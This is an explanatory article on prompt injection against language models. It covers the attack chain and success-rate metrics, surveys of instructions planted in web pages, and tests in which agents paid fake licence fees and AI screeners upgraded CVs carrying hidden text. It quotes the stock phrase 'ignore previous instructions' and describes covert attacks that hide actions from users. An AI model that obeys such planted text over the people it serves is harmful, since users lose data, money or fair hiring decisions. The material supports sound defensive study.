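# Why some prompt injection attempts work in deployment and others quietly fail

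## What is prompt injection, and when has an attempt worked?

In a prompt injection, someone who is not entitled to direct a language model puts instructions in its input to change what the model does. The instructions are plain text and can sit in a web page, an email, a code file or a CV. They can affect the model because a program passes it that text along with the instructions it ought to follow.

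The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the program can do. In *Prompt injection*, an ongoing series of blog posts, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the mild example of a translation app that starts talking like a pirate. The harm can be severe when the program is an agent, a language model that can use tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or operating a browser. An attacker can get an agent with access to someone's mailbox to hand over the emails in it.

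### What the model receives

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. This request is the user task. The model cannot read the inbox directly, so it relies on the harness, the software that fetches content, passes it to the model, runs tool calls and enforces permissions. The harness first combines the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one block of text. The model responds with a tool call for the latest messages. The harness runs the call and adds the messages to the same block of text, and the model continues from there. The model's context is all the text it has at one moment, whether from the developer, the user or retrieved content.

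Suppose one of the emails comes from a stranger and asks the assistant reading it to forward the user's messages to an outside address. (Willison has used versions of this example since 2023.) A human secretary would notice that a stranger was making an odd request, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, in which the stranger's sentence and the user's have the same form.

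Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the context in role tags, which label it as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and by training models to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's activations which tag surrounded a passage. When they ran the classifiers on text whose style didn't match its tag, the predictions mostly followed the style. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifiers identified passages written like a model's private reasoning as reasoning whether they had the correct tags, no tags or user tags. They also identified text written like a user's message mainly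 as user text, even inside a tool-output tag. Ye and colleagues think this confusion is the mechanism behind prompt injection, and in their tests attacks succeeded more often when the measured confusion was greater. Measuring it requires access to a model's activations, so the explanation remains an inference for closed commercial models.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as a login form and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no basis for such a fix, because underneath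 they only predict the next token from the text so far. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Classical cases have a remedy, but David C doubts that prompt injection does.

This doesn't mean that models usually follow instructions in strangers' emails. Training and clearer marking of outside content make that less likely, sometimes by a lot. But no developer can guarantee that a model will never do it, which is why so much of the evidence on prompt injection is reported as rates.

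### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The forwarding email is an indirect prompt injection because it reaches the model through content the system reads while working. Direct injection, in which the text arrives in the user's own message, was noticed first. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says that the security company Preamble privately reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, but Preamble didn't go public until 22 September. By then Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 was given a passage to translate and instead obeyed an instruction inside it. The day after Goodside's posts, Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison chose the name because the attack resembled SQL injection, since developers were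 building applications by appending a user's text to a fixed prompt, and hoped for a similar fix. A note added to the post in April 2023 describes that fix as extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) was an early academic paper on prompt injection. It covered two attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with another, and prompt leaking, which gets the model to reveal the developer's instructions. In both, the attacker was the application's user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could also affect someone else's session remotely by planting text where an application was likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications of their own. They argued that processing retrieved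 text is comparable to running a stranger's code.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by whether the attacker is the primary user or a third party. In the indirect case, the user is often the victim. Classifying attacks by who the attacker is nearly always gives the same answer as classifying them by how the text reaches the model. Greshake and colleagues mention an exception, in which a website slips extra text into whatever a visitor copies and the visitor then pastes it into a chatbot. The injection is direct by channel because the user enters the text, even though the user is the one under attack.

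Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. A jailbreak tries to get past the safety rules built into a model, such as a refusal to explain how to make a weapon. Prompt injection targets the application. Forwarding email is an ordinary task for an email assistant, and no safety rule forbids it in general; the only problem is who asked for it. Willison therefore warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may miss the forwarding request. The two do overlap, since an injection can use jailbreaking techniques, and NIST discusses jailbreaks under the heading of direct injection.

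### The chain an attempt has to pass

For the stranger's email to do damage, a good deal has to go right for the stranger.

1. **The attacker plants the text** somewhere an agent might read it. With email this is as easy as pressing send. With a web page it takes control of the page, or at least of a comment box.
2. **The agent fetches it.** If the user asks for a summary of today's mail and the message came last week, nothing happens.
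3. **The text survives conversion into model input.** Harnesses rarely pass a page or message on exactly as it stands. They may extract the visible text, drop comments and metadata, or cut long documents short.
4. **The model follows it** rather than ignoring it or reporting it to the user.
5. **The harness permits the action.** An assistant with no tool for sending mail cannot forward any, whatever the model writes.
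6. **The action has its effect.** The tool call has to be valid and the messages have to arrive.
7. **Nobody stops it.** A user may decline a confirmation request, or a monitoring team may cut the session off.

It can be hard to predict which text a system will fetch. Someone built a chatbot over the documentation for one of Willison's software projects, and Willison reports that when asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a gerbil. The chatbot's search ranked passages by similarity and always returned something. The nearest match was a passage in the release notes containing an example prompt that told a model to play a gerbil. This does not meet the definition of an attack because nobody meant any harm, but the text went through the same stages as hostile text would.

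How a harness converts content to text matters most on the web. Khodayari, Zhang and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found most planted instructions in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers and comments. A model receives those instructions only if the harness keeps those parts when it converts the page to text.

Developers add safeguards at the later links, meaning protections around the model such as a classifier, a permission check or a confirmation step, though a classifier that screens incoming text works earlier, before the model reads it. David C recommends putting most of the effort into safeguards that do not rely on a language model, and also suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones will appear in the log. Some attacks skip part of the chain. If the planted text only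 asks for a misleading summary, the attack takes effect when the summary appears on the user's screen, without any tool call that the harness could refuse.

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Say attackers make 1,000 attempts. Agents fetch a fifth of the planted texts, and half of those survive conversion. The model follows 4 in 100 of the instructions it receives. The harness permits half of the resulting actions. Assume, to keep the sum short, that every permitted action has its effect and that nobody intervenes. Each figure is a share of the attempts that passed the link before it, so the chance of getting all the way through is the product:

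0.2 (fetched) × 0.5 (survives conversion) × 0.04 (followed) × 0.5 (permitted) = 0.002

That is 2 in 1,000 attempts, with the count falling from 1,000 to 200, then 100, then 4, then 2. A reader who saw only the final figure might think the model resisted 998 attacks, when it faced only 100.

Very different systems can arrive at the same figure. All the numbers below are invented too.

| Invented system | Fetched | Survives conversion | Followed | Permitted | Overall |
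|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Resistant model, permissive harness | 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Compliant model, strict harness | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

An operator who sees only the right-hand column cannot tell the two systems apart, and the difference could become important. If the operator of the compliant model relaxes its permissions, so that the harness allows half of the requested actions instead of 1 in 100, the overall rate rises from 2 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000. The permissive system's rate cannot rise this way, because its harness already allows everything.

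### Counting successes and failures

The 998 failures in the worked example are of three kinds. In 900, the model never received the injected text, either because no agent fetched it or because conversion removed it, so these are non-encounters. In 96, the model received the text but did not follow it, which is resistance. In the other 2, the model followed the instruction but the harness blocked the action, so they count as neither non-encounters nor resistance.

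A model can resist prompt injection for more than one reason. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that identifies a passage as tool output, and so ignores any command in it, from one that has only learned to recognise familiar attacks. Both resist familiar attacks, but only the first can be expected to resist new ones. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks.

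Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it can't be interpreted until both are defined. In the worked example, the rate is 0.2% if every planted text counts as an attempt and 2% if only the texts that reached the model count. Among the texts that reached the model, the rate is 4% if "success" means that the model followed the instruction, regardless of what the harness did next. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were about 3% of attempts, which is the rate the paper reports, and 13% of submissions. The scenarios started with the injected text already in the agent's context, and attackers could see the conversation beforehand.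 The paper therefore describes its results as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do to an agent, not as a measure of how often attacks happen in the world.

Their definition of success is stricter than most in that, for 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the injected text instructs it to mark a deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. A covert success is an injection that succeeds and leaves no sign in the answer the user sees.

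Attackers can also try more than once. Success within k attempts is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If every try has the same chance p and the tries are independent, this chance equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the invented rate of 0.002, the chance is about 2% for 10 tries, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000.

Independence is a large assumption, though. Suppose the 0.2 for fetching means that agents always read a fifth of the pages and never read the rest. An attacker who keeps rewriting the text on one page would then have at most a 20% chance of ever succeeding, even after 1,000 tries. The formula suits static attacks, which the attacker fixes in advance, but it can underestimate the success of adaptive attacks, which may grow more effective with each try as the attacker revises them against the system under test.

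An attacker needs to know something about the target to adapt an attack to it. Someone who plants text on a public page often knows nothing about the target, not even the name of the model that will read the text. They have to rely on transfer, which is when an attack made for one model works on another.

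## What instructions have been found planted on the web, and do models obey them?

Several groups have searched the public web for planted instructions. The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues (April 2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion URLs from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

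The researchers collected phrases typical of prompt injection from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then expanded the list to 3,963 phrases by swapping in alternative verbs, targets and identities. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet addresses and so find servers that no web page links to. The three sources produced 31,206 matches, many of them harmless, since a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same phrases as a real injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling near-identical cases as a group and inspecting the rest individually. As a shortcut, they accepted every match in an HTTP response header (the lines a server sends ahead of the page itself) as genuine. They kept just under half of the matches, which left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

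The Censys and Shodan queries targeted injections, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common they are. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections in Common Crawl on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. They call this a lower bound because their method can miss unfamiliar wording, languages other than English, text inside images and text that a site shows only to AI agents.

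### Who plants the text, and what for

Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who post content on a platform, such as employers with job ads. Only 1.8% came from visitors' comments and similar contributions, but Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where people other than the site operator write most of the content.

Few of the injections try to steal anything. The researchers allowed an injection to have several aims, so the following figures add up to more than the total:

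- 8,894 try to disrupt the system that reads them. Nearly all of these ask for garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition, while 157 contain commands meant to damage a database or a computer.
- 4,093 try to protect content, for example by forbidding AI developers to train on it or reuse personal details.
- 3,096 try to expose bots, typically by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a telltale phrase.
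- 2,632 tell the model to drop its instructions for no purpose that the researchers could identify.
- 1,521 try to improve someone's reputation. They promote a product, demand a positive review or, in 48 cases, recommend a job candidate.
- 13, on 10 hosts, ask for secrets or for the developer's instructions.

A site owner who plants garbage text to annoy scrapers may have a fair grievance, but the text still counts as prompt injection because the owner is not entitled to direct the scraper's model. Readers who see only a headline figure of 15,387 injections may therefore assume much more crime than the list above contains.

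The wording is repetitive. After replacing variable parts such as numbers, the researchers grouped the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which made up 95% of cases. The most frequent template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, a request to repeat one fixed string endlessly, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data. Almost the same number of hosts, 1,017, used a header called X-LLM, so a single deployment may well account for half of the study's hosts.

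About 99% of the injections tell the model to drop its existing task and do something else, and 43% add jailbreak-style language. The share across the whole web could be quite different from 99%, because many of the search phrases were variants of "ignore previous instructions" and were bound to find injections of that type. The search would have missed an injection that posed as an ordinary part of the page and used no stock phrase.

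Few of these texts are meant for people to read. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, mainly response headers, structured data for search engines, comments and metadata. Of the 4,608 in ordinary page elements, 59% were hidden with techniques such as tiny or low-contrast text, and only 5% were visible when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026. Most of the rest were gone by then.

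### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the planted text works. They removed duplicates, drew 100 distinct injections at random, and took one page for each. Thirteen models had to summarise every page in four formats:

- plain text, with the HTML markup stripped out;
- the HTML source, including tags, scripts and comments;
- the raw response, which adds the headers and other data from the server;
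- a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it.

The researchers checked each of the 5,200 runs by hand to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising. They counted 81 runs (1.6%) in which it had. Each distinct wording had the same chance of being selected, so this rate is an average over wordings. A few templates account for most injections on the web, so the chance that a randomly chosen one succeeds may differ.

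The format made a large difference. The last column below is recalculated without the runs in which the model gave no usable answer.

| Page format | Obeyed | Failed with an error | Obeyed, failed runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The researchers' explanation is that markup reveals which text is hidden. A model that reads the HTML can tell that a sentence is in a comment or an invisible element, but that information is lost once a harness converts the page to plain text.

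They also warn against taking the low HTML and raw figures as evidence that models resisted the instructions. Both formats are long, and some pages exceeded the context window, the most text a model can take in, so the model failed before it could obey or refuse. These failures explain part of the gap between HTML and plain text, but probably not most of it. For HTML to match the plain-text rate, models would have had to obey in about 14% of the failed runs, but the highest rate the researchers report for any group of models in any format is 8%.

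The formats also don't all contain the same injections. Stripping HTML normally removes comments, attributes and metadata, and response headers are not in the HTML. Some of the 100 injections therefore probably never reached the model in the plain-text format, and in those runs it would not have encountered an injection. A snapshot may likewise omit elements that the browser doesn't draw. Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many injections survived each conversion. If conversion to plain text removed many of them, models obeyed the ones they received more than 3.9% of the time. The low snapshot rate might be due as much to missing text as to helpful structure.

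Model class mattered too. Size here means the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

| Model class | Models | Runs | Obeyed | Flagged the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion) | 3 | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 5 | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 3 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
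| Closed-source | 2 | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The three small models produced 50 of the 81 successes. On plain text they obeyed 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other classes. The closed-source row covers only GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, and its 0.6% amounts to five runs, so it is weak evidence about commercial models in general. It is also unclear why large models did worse than medium ones. One of the three large models was Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, so the difference may partly reflect age rather than size.

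"Flagged" means that the model's answer explicitly identified an injection. This happened in 838 runs, about 16%. Models that flagged an injection usually didn't follow it, but in six of these runs the model obeyed anyway, for example by returning the requested output along with a warning about the page, or by switching to German. An operator who counts warnings as blocked attacks would wrongly count these six as blocked.

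Most often, the model wrote its summary without obeying the injection or mentioning it. This happened in about 3,600 runs, or 70%, assuming no failed run was also counted as flagged. A reader can't tell from the summary alone whether the model ignored the injection or never received it.

These results cover only one task, writing a single summary without tools. The researchers did not test complete agents, and they point out that system prompts, longer tasks and other safeguards could raise or lower the rates. The results also don't show whether a model that follows a page's instruction to print a silly word would follow one to send an email.

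### What the security companies found

Google reported its own search for planted instructions in the same month, also using Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Google's researchers matched known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most results of a naive search were educational material about prompt injection. The rest fell into much the same groups as in the academic study: pranks, attempts to boost a business in AI answers, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of malicious texts aimed at stealing data or deleting files. Google also found a benign group that the academic study doesn't list separately, in which page authors want AI summaries to include useful context for the reader.

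Google judged the injection attempts unsophisticated. The few data-theft attempts were crude, and Google saw little use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Google also thought the file-deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed.

Other companies describe the same web in more alarming terms. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, presents twelve cases and concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection. Its most elaborate example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 injection attempts aimed at getting an AI ad reviewer to approve it. This case is more worrying than a request for random numbers because the attacker stood to gain from it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker.

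In Unit 42's telemetry on web threats, 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. The share for destruction is far above the roughly 1% that Khodayari and colleagues found for command injections. Unit 42 gives no totals, and a security company's telemetry may well contain more hostile sites than a general archive does, so the percentages don't show how common such text is on the web as a whole. The two sources also differ on visibility. Visible plain text was Unit 42's most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Part of the difference must come from response headers, which hold about half of the injections in the academic study and aren't among Unit 42's delivery methods.

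Unit 42 also rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, because it says it has little visibility into which techniques succeed. So a short hidden request to delete a database is rated "critical" even if no model has ever obeyed it.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by the Forcepoint researcher Sewani and also from April 2026, has the same problem. The ten texts include two attempts to obtain money, an attempt to get files deleted and a request for an API key. Sewani concludes that every attack ends with a real-world action, but reports no test of the texts on a model and no victim. Some of the texts look less dangerous on inspection. The one requesting an API key also tells the assistant not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so it may be there to stop contestants from using AI. Another is a request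 for a poem about corn, and a third is an instruction to insert the word "cows" into summaries.

Sewani takes the reuse of wording across domains as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse, but write that their data shows the practice has become routine and does not show coordination. People copying a joke from one another would also produce repeated wording.

Adding these reports' attack counts together would count some attacks twice. A site that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Unit 42's and Sewani's lists. A fake running blog that tries to make agents buy shoes is among Unit 42's cases and also among the related sites in a later Zscaler report.

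### Planted text that did work on an agent

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. It is the only report in this group that tested live criminal pages on an agent with tools. The first campaign used a site posing as documentation for a Python library. Its operators had stuffed the page with keywords so that it would rank well in searches, and an agent looking for the library would be likely to fetch it. Most attackers who plant text leave that step to chance. The operators then used hidden text and structured data to tell the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence.

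Zscaler built an autonomous coding assistant that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. Of the 26 models Zscaler tested, four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Four out of 26 is 15% of models, which isn't directly comparable to the 1.6% of runs in the summarisation test. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model. It deliberately used a setup that favoured the attacker, to measure the maximum exposure.

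It is also unclear how much the hidden text contributed to the result. The visible page offered human developers the same licence, with the same ways to pay. Zscaler doesn't report a run with the hidden instructions removed, so some of the four models may have fallen for an ordinary scam. That may not reassure anyone running an agent with a payment card, but it limits what can be concluded from the test about prompt injection.

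The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. A hidden passage told models to ignore earlier instructions and rank the fake site first. Zscaler asked the same number of models which sites were trustworthy. None accepted the fake when they could compare it with the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake site. Zscaler again did not test a version without the hidden passage, so the imitation alone may have been enough to convince these two models.

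It is unknown whether the payment scam ever worked on a real agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects that the payments came from earlier attacks. A later section covers confirmed compromises of named products, but the evidence for those doesn't come from web surveys.

A more recent test shows that compliance can depend heavily on the user's request. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) ran three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against test headers containing instructions. Everyday jobs such as checking whether a site was online brought the headers into the models' context. Even so, the models did not follow the instructions by default, but they complied in seven of the nine runs in which the user had asked them to do what the site said. That request gave the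 site some authority, so this is a borderline case of injection, though a busy person might make such a request without thinking of the headers.

### Is planted text becoming more common?

Malicious injections on the web are probably becoming more common, though the evidence is thin. The most readily available figure comes from Google, which found a 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026 by repeatedly scanning Common Crawl snapshots. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

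Khodayari and colleagues took the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and checked older copies in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier, so planted text tends to stay in place. These figures can't be used to measure growth, because the sample excluded pages that had an injection in 2024 and later removed it.

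The low obedience rates are less reassuring because planted instructions last. New systems can keep reading a planted text for a year or more, even if its author has forgotten it. If 1,000 different systems summarised such a page, about 16 would obey the instruction at the experiment's average rate.

Andrews's newer survey of headers covered 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, and found 7,959 sites sending headers aimed at AI systems. Almost all were harmless, and 7,271 of the sites used them to point agents to other resources. Thirty sites attempted injection, 22 of them as pranks. A week later, Andrews's company, Signals Corps, scanned llms.txt files, in which website owners leave guidance for AI systems. Of 113,457 sites, two had files containing injection attempts.

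For comparison, the academic study found operator-placed injections of all kinds, including header injections, on 179 hosts in a Common Crawl sample about five and a half times as large. The methods differ too much to give a growth rate, but nothing here suggests that header injections multiplied in the eleven months between the two crawls.

Criminal interest may be growing faster than the amount of planted text on public pages. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. Such tools could produce pages like the fake Python documentation, which did more damage in testing than thousands of copied jokes are likely to do. Surveys of Common Crawl would miss attacks by email, in private documents or on most social networks. Google has said it will cover social media in a separate study.

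### Does an "ignore previous instructions" line generally work?

The belief that this type of instruction makes a model abandon its task dates from 2022, when GPT-3 did so in the examples that made prompt injection famous. Khodayari and colleagues tested the belief fairly directly on later models, using 100 texts from a collection in which 99% contain such an instruction. In more than 98% of runs, the models either carried on without obeying or failed for other reasons. Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, in about one run in twelve. The belief is therefore wrong as a general claim, at least when a model is writing a simple summary of web text with planted instructions.

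The experiment does not show that the line is useless, because it did not compare the same injections with and without it. The line might make injections slightly more effective against weak models and less effective against stronger ones, which have had years of exposure to that exact phrase. This would fit Ye and colleagues' suspicion that current defences rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks, as well as the higher flagging rates of the medium, large and closed-source models.

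The surveys found these planted instructions because they contain familiar phrases, and models may resist them for the same reason. Instructions that avoided the stock wording would be missing from both the counts and the obedience test, so 1.6% is best read as the success rate of the crude text that makes up most of what researchers have found.

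## Do hidden instructions in CVs and research papers sway AI screeners?

The tests on web pages measured whether a model would drop its task. An applicant who hides text in a CV only wants the model to rate them higher while it carries on screening. Many job seekers believe the trick works. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, describes how it spread through TikTok videos and Reddit forums. Applicants add a line in white type, invisible on the page, instructing the screening model to call them highly qualified. Some researchers have hidden similar instructions in their papers to sway reviewers who use chatbots.

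The belief that hidden instructions sway AI screeners rests largely on anecdotes. One graduate in the article got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. But the second batch went out later and to different employers, and nobody knows whether a language model read either version. People who tried the trick and heard nothing back also have less reason to talk about it.

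### How many CVs contain hidden text

Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles some 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained hidden instructions. The staffing company ManpowerGroup put the share at roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, but its head of AI solutions told The Independent that the share across all CVs was probably in single digits.

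Greenhouse's 1% figure looks low next to its own survey, in which 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters (Fortune, 2025). The 41% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of applications, so someone who used hidden text in one of a hundred applications would add much more to the 41% than to the 1%. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Detectors may miss many cases, or respondents may have taken the question to cover more than hidden text.

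The best count comes from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 real CVs held by the recruiting company hireEZ for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see, and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound, but their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, which would lower the count. They also found nothing hidden in 100 CVs that both of their detectors had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in 2 or 3% of the passed CVs, which would be more than the share they flagged.

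More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden skills, job requirements copied from the advertisement, or invented experience, but no instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection", but a list of skills doesn't tell a model to do anything, so strictly it isn't prompt injection. Applying their percentages to their counts gives around 140 CVs with hidden instructions, or about 1 in 1,400.

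Hidden keywords are also older than AI screening. In the hireEZ dataset that goes back furthest, 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs had hidden text between 2019 and 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, when the press was reporting a craze. Hidden instructions could have been spreading even as hidden text became rarer overall, because they made up 9.5% of the hidden text in the more recent of the two datasets, against 4.3% in the other.

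### What the text does once a model reads it

A screening model makes one judgement and has no tools, so a hidden instruction works by changing the rating itself, much as an injection can work by making a summary misleading. If the model is swayed, only the person who reads the rating can keep the attack from succeeding.

Success is also harder to define for a rating than for an action such as forwarding emails, because a rating can move by any amount and the researcher has to decide how much movement counts. Ratings vary even without an attack. When Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, gave three models the same 463 pairs of jobs and candidates, all three agreed on only 20.7% of them. Experienced human raters didn't do much better on a smaller set. A test therefore needs a rating of the same CV without the hidden text, and preferably a margin for noise.

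Mu and colleagues took 150 pairs of real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles and asked models to rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They tried four kinds of planted text: direct instructions, hidden keywords, invented experience, and false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. They tested each kind in four places, compared each CV with its clean version, and counted any upgrade as a success. The table gives the share of candidates upgraded for the commercial models, averaged over the four places.

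| Model | Instruction | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | False job notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

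Direct instructions, which the social media advice recommends, were rarely the most effective text. False job notices usually worked better, perhaps because they changed the standard the model applied without changing its task.

The results in the two bottom rows are strange. Mu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's safety training is responsible, because it is based on whether an output is harmful, and a flattering rating is harmless. But GPT-5 mini with high reasoning presumably had the same training, and it upgraded far fewer candidates. The minimal-reasoning models also reacted to a bare list of keywords about as often as to a command, which suggests they weren't following instructions and may have accepted whatever the profile contained.

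The measure also has a ceiling, because a model cannot upgrade a candidate it already rates as a strong match. In the 463-pair comparison, one small DeepSeek model gave that rating to about a third of candidates, so its success rates could hardly have gone much above two thirds, however susceptible it was to hidden instructions. A strict model leaves more room for upgrades and can therefore look more vulnerable.

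The most worrying result concerns the 19 pairs that all three human raters saw and rejected. Without an attack, the models agreed with the raters 94.7% of the time. With planted text, the models rated 42.2% of these candidates as potential or strong matches, averaged over all models, methods and places. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, but an effect this large is unlikely to be noise.

Mu and colleagues also tested a simple defence, a one-sentence instruction to the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. It cut the success of direct instructions on GPT-5 from 82.6% to 8.4%, but false job notices still worked 74.9% of the time. It also made the model reject more honest applicants, lowering the share of candidates accepted from 46.2% to 33.7% in a test without planted text.

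### When applicants compete

Employers usually compare applicants with one another. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by having GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, with and without a sentence added to one of them. One version of the sentence only praised the candidate, while the other told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. The researchers counted any rise in that candidate's rank as a success.

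| Pool and model | Praise: success | Praise: places gained | Instruction: success | Instruction: places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal candidates, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.2% | 4.2 | 85.4% | 4.1 |
| Equal candidates, GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 0.6 | 59.7% | 2.4 |
| Less experienced candidate in a mixed pool, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.0% | 3.0 | 93.2% | 6.5 |
| Less experienced candidate in a mixed pool, GPT-4o mini | 6.8% | 0.0 | 45.6% | 2.6 |

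Among equal candidates, the hidden sentence succeeded with DeepSeek almost as often as it could. The limit was about 90%, because one CV in ten was already in first place and couldn't rise. Praise worked as well as an order with DeepSeek, which again suggests that the model treated the sentence as evidence about the candidate. GPT-4o mini mostly ignored the praise but responded to the order.

In the mixed pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. If DeepSeek normally ranked the more experienced candidates first, the others would start in eighth place on average, and a gain of 6.5 places would lift one of them to first or second. That would usually be enough to get an interview if the recruiter followed the ranking.

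The advantage shrank as more candidates hid instructions. When DeepSeek ranked equal candidates, the advantage had almost disappeared once about 80% of them did so. If the hireEZ count is roughly right, far fewer real applicants use the trick, and those who do will seldom compete with each other. If the 41% in Greenhouse's survey is closer to the truth, much of the benefit may already be gone.

Direct instructions worked on GPT-4o mini 12.6% of the time in one study and 59.7% in the other. These rates don't contradict each other, because moving a CV up one place among near-identical CVs is much easier than moving it from "no match" to "potential match". All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

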